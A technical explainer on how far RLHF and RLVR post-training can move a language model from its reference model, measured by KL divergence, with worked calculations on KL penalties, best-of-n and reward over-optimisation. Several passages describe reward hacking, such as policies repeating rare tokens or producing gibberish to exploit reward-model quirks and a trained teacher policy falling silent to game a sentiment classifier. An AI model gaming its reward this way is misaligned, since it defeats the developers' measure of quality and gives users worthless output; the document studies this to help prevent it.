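# How far post-training can move a language model from its base model before its output degrades

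## What post-training changes, and how the change is measured

A large language model begins as a *base model*, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training is all the training that follows. It turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, follows instructions or works through a mathematics problem before giving a result. Developers do this by adjusting the same network, and if they move it too far from the base model, it starts to write badly.

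The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two outputs to show how post-training usually changes a model's output without degrading it. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling act and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped.

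Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores instead of example responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then generates its own responses and shifts towards those the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the score, for instance by checking a final numerical answer. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name RLVR in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, and DeepSeek-R1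 made the method famous. Lambert estimates that post-training took only about 5% of the compute behind R1, and that share has been growing in newer models.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model being trained. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen model from which developers measure the policy's drift. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of the same book, that this is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. A small drift from an SFT checkpoint therefore does not show how far SFT had already moved the model from its base.

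Output starts to degrade when training optimizes too hard for the reward. Lambert lists what a model produces when a run goes "off the rails": repeated text, switches between languages, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an absurd answer. The reward can keep rising while this happens.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains why training can degrade a model's output even when the reward measures quality perfectly. If training maximises only reward, and one response scores highest, the best possible policy gives that response every time, because giving any probability to another response lowers the average reward. The paper links this collapse to less fluent, less diverse and more repetitive output. Better exploration does not prevent the collapse, because the objective itself causes it.

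### KL divergence in its two directions

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, puts a number on drift. Take a response, divide the probability that one model gives it by the probability that the other gives it, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. A great deal depends on whose responses go into the average. *Reverse KL* uses the policy's own:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

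*Forward KL* uses the reference model's, and turns the ratio over:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Although the log-ratio for a single response can be negative, the average is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

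A toy case shows what each direction punishes. Suppose that only two responses exist, a sound answer and a line of gibberish. The reference model gives the gibberish a probability of 0.001, and the policy, after some bad training, gives it 0.5. Reverse KL is then

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.76 \text{ nats},$$

while forward KL is only 0.69. The reference model almost never writes the gibberish, so the gibberish hardly enters the forward average. Now let both responses be sound. The reference model splits its probability evenly between them, and the policy gives one of them 0.999. The figures change places: reverse KL is 0.69 nats and forward KL 2.76.

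Reverse KL is sensitive to text that the policy has started to produce and the reference model would not, but it is a poor measure of lost variety. Suppose a policy drops responses that account for 99% of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Its reverse KL is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to responses that the reference model does produce. Developers mostly track reverse KL during reinforcement learning, and they often subtract a multiple of it from the reward as a penalty.

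SFT belongs to the forward direction, but with a different partner. The training data takes the place of the reference model, and Lambert derives the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{data}} \,\|\, \pi) = -H(\pi_{\mathrm{data}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. Training cannot change $H$, so lowering the SFT loss and lowering this forward KL come to the same thing. The base model appears nowhere in the expression, and nothing in the loss holds the policy near its starting point.

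*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests both directions of KL divergence as training objectives. The researchers trained a small student model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. When they used a 4-billion-parameter teacher and trained on the first 128 tokens of the student's own responses, the student scored 42.65% on the MATH500 benchmark with reverse KL and 34.31% with forward KL. When they trained on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, forward KL kept the entropy of the student's predictions up, but reverse KL drove it almost to zero and often pushed responses towards the length limit.

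Textbooks call the reverse direction "mode seeking", since it lets a model settle on a few likely outputs, and the forward direction "mass covering". These labels work well when the student has a fixed target to match, as in Zhao's experiment. They are less reliable when KL is a penalty added to a reward, because the reward and the penalty together define the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions tend to produce a concentrated target.

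Practitioners often say "KL distance", a phrase Lambert calls colloquial. KL grows as two distributions become more different, as a distance should, but it doesn't meet the formal requirements for one. Its value changes when the two distributions are swapped, as the toy case showed. It also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a base model opens its response with a certain phrase 1% of the time, the SFT model 10% and the final policy 50%. For that one choice, the reverse KL of the SFT model from the base is 0.14 nats, and that of the final policy from the SFT model is 0.51. The reverse KL of the final policy from the base is 1.61 nats, well over twice the sum. Adding the KL from successive training stages therefore doesn't give the total KL from the base.

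### Per token and per response

A response is a sequence of tokens, and KL over whole responses splits into a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The formula is the chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. When the term for position $t$ is averaged over the policy's responses, the text after $t$ has no effect, and the result is the KL between the two next-token distributions, averaged over the prefixes $y_{<t}$ that the policy writes. Because real responses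 vary in length, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) puts the sum inside the average and lets $T$ be random.

Reverse KL must be measured on openings that the policy generates, while forward KL, as Zhao and colleagues spell out, requires openings from the distribution the policy is being compared with. Reversing the direction therefore changes both the comparison at each token and the texts on which it is made. Token-level scores of the policy on openings from another source are legitimate, but their sum is not the reverse KL of the response.

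The chain rule also explains why published figures can look wildly inconsistent. Let the average KL be 0.05 nats per token and the response 500 tokens long. Then

$$0.05 \times 500 = 25 \text{ nats per response}.$$

KL values cannot be compared unless each is labeled as per token or per response. A KL of 0.05 per token adds up to 25 over a 500-token response and 200 over a 4,000-token response, so one team may report 0.05 and another 25 for runs that drifted equally far. If a model's responses grow longer during training, its per-response KL will rise even if its per-token KL stays the same.

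*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports KL divergence in nats per token for models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Over eight runs, the mean KL rose from 0.022 nats per token at an early checkpoint to 0.083, and ended at 0.082. The paper describes this drift as mild, but adds that it was measured on fixed reference answers for one extraction task and may be larger elsewhere. If the final rate held over a 500-token response generated by the trained model, the total would be 41 nats.

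Such totals are hard to interpret because a policy that has shifted slightly on every token can have the same total as one that can write only a single response. A rate of 0.05 nats per token means that the policy makes its chosen token about 5% more probable than the reference model does, taking the geometric average. Over 500 tokens, the total is 25 nats, and those factors multiply to $e^{25}$, or roughly 72 billion. A policy that has collapsed completely onto one 500-token response also has a total of about 25 nats if the reference model gives each token of that response a probability of about 95%.

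Averages also don't show where the change occurs. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B token by token with versions trained by RLVR, using the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that compares each model's predictions with the average of the two. This measure is symmetric, never exceeds $\ln 2$, and stays defined where KL may not, such as when the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. The base and trained models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under one training method, DAPO, and at more than 98% under the more conservative SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model produced much more widespread changes.

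The improvement came from the few positions that changed. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, accuracy rose gradually towards that of the trained model. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers removed the gain. An average of 0.05 nats per token may therefore mean one nat at one token in twenty and zero at the rest.

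### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

KL measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the move was an improvement. Judging that requires distinguishing the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises, from the *gold reward*, the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score, and what users would find useful is closer to the gold reward. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where increases in the proxy reward still improve the output. Some definitions are narrower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only when the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises, so a run whose quality has plateaued would not yet qualify.

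Overfitting is a different failure from over-optimization, though both can show up as a training curve that rises while the model gets worse. An overfitted model has memorised its examples. A model trained for too long on a few hundred arithmetic problems may reproduce their answers exactly but fail on new problems of the same kind. The measure of success was right, but the model did not generalise. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert gives an example of over-optimization in which a policy repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. This behaviour does generalise, so the policy will also earn high scores on prompts it has never seen while producing worthless output.

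Fresh prompts therefore expose overfitting, but detecting over-optimisation requires a grader other than the reward model used in training. Overfitting can also contribute to over-optimisation. Lambert lists overfitting in the reward model's own training as one possible source of the errors that a policy later exploits.

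## The KL budget and how training spends it

The usual safeguard against over-optimisation in RLHF is a price on drift. Training maximises the reward minus a multiple of the reverse KL:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, moving the policy ten nats further away improves the objective only if the average reward rises by more than 1.

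Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this penalty to GPT-2. They subtracted $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each response, which on average subtracts $\beta$ times the KL. The penalty kept the policy near text for which the reward model's scores were valid. In tasks where people judged only style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

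### The optimum

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

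To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to minimising a reverse KL measured from $\pi^*$ instead of the reference model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference".

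Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are 32%, 57% and 11%, and the policy has moved 0.27 nats from the reference. With $\beta = 0.25$, the third response has a probability of 98.7%, and the policy has moved 4.5 nats.

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A published $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler et al. fixed that scale by normalising their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses.

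In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training then becomes variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a model can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the whole trajectory of an agent that acts over many steps.

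In the Bayesian view, training can fail in two ways: the reward may not match what people want, which makes the target $\pi^*$ bad, or the target may be good but training may not reach it. Lowering $\beta$ gives the evidence from the reward more weight relative to the prior, so errors in the reward do more harm.

### A limit or an amount used

"KL budget" can mean a limit that developers set before training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) writes RLHF as maximising the reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \epsilon$ on every prompt, and calls $\epsilon$ an "information budget". The optimum has the same tilted form as before, except that $\beta$ is replaced by a Lagrange multiplier, the number that enforces the limit.

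"KL budget" can also mean the KL that a run ends up using. Lambert describes this as the optimisation distance "spent". A run with no KL limit or penalty still has a budget in this sense, which developers can read from the training logs.

In theory, limiting the KL and penalizing it with a coefficient $\beta$ lead to the same family of policies. The developer can set either the final KL or $\beta$, but doesn't know beforehand what the other will be. Unlike a per-prompt limit, a limit on the average KL allows large shifts on some prompts. A policy that averages 6 nats could have moved 60 nats on one prompt in ten and not at all on the others.

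Developers can also enforce a limit by stopping the run when its KL reaches a threshold. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit KL penalty instead often makes little difference. However, in an experiment in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the KL of a standard RLHF run overshot and then fell back as the run converged, producing a hook in the plot of reward against KL. An early-stopping rule could have ended that run during the overshoot.

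### Adjusting beta to reach a target

Ziegler's team found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t), \qquad K_\beta = 0.1$$

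The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, and the clip limits it to 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so the new coefficient is

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.102.$$

The penalty for a given amount of drift is now 2% larger. If the measured KL had been 3, the same rule would have lowered $\beta$ to 0.098. No step can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 consecutive steps at the maximum increase.

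The KL targets were 6 nats for making text vividly descriptive and 10 nats for making it positive and happy. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so the targets work out to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The summarisation tasks instead used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

A controller does not guarantee stable training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested one with an initial coefficient of 0.05 in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler's team had also used. The reward began to fall partway through training, by which point the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but also a much higher KL.

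Lambert reports that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$, or to no KL term at all in many RLVR recipes. The training code open-instruct uses a constant 0.05, and the developers of TRL, a widely used training library, have deleted its adaptive controller. A fixed coefficient is simpler and keeps the target $\pi^*$ the same throughout the run, whereas changing $\beta$ moves it. However, a fixed coefficient doesn't let developers choose the final KL.

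A fixed coefficient can also be hard to set. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tried a constant penalty per token. Once their policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised it enough to prevent this, the policy never learned much. They replaced the penalty with a network design that keeps the policy from exceeding a given KL over an episode, and raised that limit gradually during training.

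Some newer methods divide the budget unevenly. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varies the KL budget with problem difficulty, as part of training a model to reason briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones.

### What a budget buys

Rewards that mark each answer right or wrong make it possible to calculate the price of success exactly. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model answers a prompt correctly. One policy that is always right simply discards the reference model's wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Each correct response becomes $1/p$ times as probable, so the log-ratio is $\ln(1/p)$ for every response the policy gives, and so is the average:

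$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

At $p = 0.01$ this gives 4.6 nats, the same as in the earlier example of a policy that dropped 99% of the reference model's probability. It gives 0.69 nats at $p = 0.5$ and 13.8 nats at $p = 10^{-6}$. The KL is the same whether the solution is 50 tokens long or 5,000.

Among policies that are always right, the filtered distribution just described has the smallest KL from the reference model. For any such policy $q$, the KL from the reference model equals $\ln(1/p)$ plus the KL of $q$ from the filtered distribution, and the second term is never negative. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the penalised optimum approaches the filtered distribution as $\beta$ falls towards zero.

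Partial success costs less. If the policy is to be right with probability $\mu$, the minimum KL is

$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

This is the KL between two distributions over two outcomes, right and wrong. Raising the success rate from $p = 0.01$ to 50% requires 1.6 nats, about a third of what a success rate of 100% requires.

The formula also shows why the same $\beta$ can have such different effects. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% success requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.455 if it succeeds half the time. The policy moves 1.8 nats from the reference model in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If the reference model already succeeds 90% of the time, the policy doesn't need to move, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. He recommends choosing the success rate and calculating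 $\beta$ from it, although that requires an estimate of $p$.

A real run may use far more KL divergence than the minimum needed to always be right. A policy that always repeats one correct answer $y$ is always right, but its KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. If the reference model gives $y$ a probability of $10^{-20}$, which is unremarkable for a long text, the divergence is 46 nats. The 41 nats above the minimum add no accuracy and remove all variety from the policy's answers.

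Dymetman argues that training may produce such a policy anyway, because a network can memorise one answer far more easily than it can reproduce the filtered distribution. His toy example uses three-token sequences, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. A model that chooses the third token based only on the second cannot reproduce the varied set of correct sequences, but it can pass every time by always writing the same one.

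A very small $\beta$ can make memorisation score higher than a varied policy. Suppose that a network can reach only two policies: the memorised answer, at 46 nats, and a varied policy that is right 95% of the time, at 4.2 nats. With $\beta = 0.01$, the varied policy scores higher on the objective, by 0.91 to 0.54. With $\beta = 0.001$, the extra 5 percentage points of accuracy outweigh the extra KL, and memorisation scores higher, by 0.954 to 0.946. Dymetman presents this collapse into memorisation as a qualitative prediction, since he has no proof that it must happen in a real language model.

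### The price of best-of-n, and of reinforcement learning

Best-of-$n$ sampling raises the reward without training the model. The reference model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This procedure amounts to a new policy, with a KL that researchers long took to be exactly

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, so all possible responses can be ranked by reward. Let $u$ be the chosen response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the reference model is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is therefore also the ratio of the best-of-$n$ policy to the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over best-of-$n$ draws, $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln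 u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$, it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the expression is only an upper bound. It also proved that the chosen response beats a fresh response from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as measured by the reward used to choose it.

| Samples ($n$) | KL, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
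|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

The bound is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that the $n$ samples rarely include the same one twice. Otherwise, it can be far too high. Beirami and his co-workers give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The KL cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any $n$, because the policy can at most produce the good output every time.

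Right-or-wrong rewards produce the same gap because all correct responses tie. If each response has probability $p = 0.01$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct response in $n = 16$ samples is 15%. If the procedure breaks ties at random, the two-outcome formula gives the actual KL, 0.27 nats instead of 1.8.

To reach a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model with best-of-$n$, a developer would have to draw about 60,000 samples per prompt. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can go this far because it changes the model's probabilities directly, so it doesn't depend on sampling responses that are rare under the base model.

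Reinforcement learning usually uses more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same reward. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-$n$ achieved higher win rates than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at equal KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the same literature more cautiously, reporting that best-of-$n$ does as well or better if the reward model choosing the response is accurate.

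The size of the excess depends on the algorithm and the length of training, so no single multiplier converts one into the other. Ziegler's team estimated the highest reward possible at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After 2 million training episodes, PPO was still well short of that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. Changing the algorithm also helped in *Dense Reward for Free*, where a method called ABC, which gives the policy a more detailed reward signal, earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL.

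Aminian and his co-workers use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that a policy's KL divergence from the base model limits its gain in average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the gain is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, a policy that has moved 0.02 nats can have gained at most 0.1. At 2 nats or more, the bound no longer rules anything out, because it is at least 1 and the gain can't exceed 1 anyway.

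### What a budget permits

The two-outcome formula applies to any division of responses into two groups, so it can also price bad behaviour. Let $p$ now stand for the probability that the reference model produces some kind of gibberish, and $\mu$ for the probability that the policy does. The KL must then be at least $\kappa(\mu)$, and it equals this figure if the policy leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. Suppose that the reference model writes gibberish once in a million responses and the policy writes it half the time. The minimum is

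$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999999} \approx 6.2 \text{ nats}.$$

The 10-nat target that Ziegler's team set for happy text would have allowed this. Making every response gibberish takes 13.8 nats. With a budget of 25 nats, a kind of output that the reference model produces once in about $2 \times 10^{22}$ responses can become half of all output. So a budget of tens of nats per response does not by itself rule out nonsense.

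Occasional nonsense adds even less KL. Raising the frequency of the same gibberish from one response in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats, because the large log-ratio applies to only 1% of the responses in the average. Users would notice the change long before a developer could detect it in the total KL.

A KL limit still provides some protection. If the reference model gives an output a probability of zero, no policy with a finite KL can produce it. A limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, does not give this protection. Cohen and his co-workers prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference policy would never take them. However, language models normally give every string of tokens a nonzero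 probability, so the protection from KL seldom applies.

Whether training uses the KL budget on gibberish depends on the reward. For example, a reward model might score every sound response 0 and gibberish 3, where gibberish makes up one in a million of the base model's responses. The optimal policy under the KL penalty then multiplies the odds of gibberish by $\exp(3/\beta)$. Gibberish makes up 0.04% of responses at $\beta = 0.5$, nearly half at $\beta = 0.22$, and almost all at $\beta = 0.1$. In all three cases the objective works as designed, and the error is in the reward model's scores.

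Cohen and his co-workers showed how a policy can make its output much worse on a small KL budget. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The open language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored by a small classifier. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the policy had a strict total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

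With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing too, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more of these empty exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher said nothing only part of the time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat policy in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat policy in 89%.

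The first few responses accounted for most of the KL. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so each empty reply makes the next one more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the first empty reply a probability of 1%, the second 10%, the third 50% and every later one 95%. Twenty empty replies in a row then add up to 8.5 nats, of which the first three contribute 7.6 and each later one only about 0.05.

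A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to confine a policy to one response in 22,026, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. Cohen's team doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data contained a teacher who kept answering with silence. The policy had therefore probably moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates it. They argue that an imitator cannot confidently rule out everything people would never do, especially in unfamiliar situations, and that simple behaviours are the hardest to rule out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the small probability that the imitator still gives these behaviours.

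They prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator. Once something unprecedented has happened, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward while its KL from the imitator stays within a limit that depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described, not on how long the episode continues. No practical language model is such an imitator, and they acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the argument.

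A low KL per token did not prevent empty replies either. When the team made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, the average KL per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because the longer conversations left more time after the switch. The team therefore advises practitioners to watch the total KL. But the total can also miss differences in behavior. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compared policies and found large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect.

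## How output quality changes as KL grows

As a policy moves away from its reference model, the proxy reward usually keeps rising, while the gold reward rises for a time and then falls. Measuring the gold reward with human raters is expensive because every point on the curve needs many new ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead.

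The gold reward was the score given by a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the team used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using best-of-$n$ or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that had already gone through SFT, and nearly all PPO runs had no KL penalty. The team set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

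### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement fades. Both values differ by method. Gao's team tried several formulas and kept the ones that fit best, without deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

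The peak of each curve is where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b},$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \qquad R = b\,d.$$

The coefficients in this example are invented because the paper plots its own without printing their values. For best-of-$n$, let $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$. The gold reward peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples per prompt. It falls to 0.6 at 9 nats and returns to its starting value of zero at 16. For reinforcement learning, let $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. The gold reward peaks at 1.48 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats. It then declines slowly, to 1.39 at 100 nats and zero at about 400.

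These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much noisier. Gao and his co-authors show the best-of-$n$ answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

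Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, then selecting for a high proxy score raises the gold reward by half a point for every point of proxy reward, so more optimisation always helps.

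### What moves the peak

With larger proxy models, the peak was higher and came at a larger KL. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $b$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the reinforcement learning peak, a small change in $b$ moves that peak a long way. In the invented example, lowering $b$ by 10% shifts the reinforcement learning peak from 55 nats to 106, but the best-of-$n$ peak only from 4 to 4.9. A small error in the fit would shift the predicted peak just as much.

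More preference data also helped, although the coefficients did not follow a clean law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data for one pass improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not improve it.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. Gao's team tested only these two sizes.

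In *Lecture 9*, Lambert reads the plots as showing that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-$n$. Each PPO step starts from the policy the last step produced, so KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao's team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

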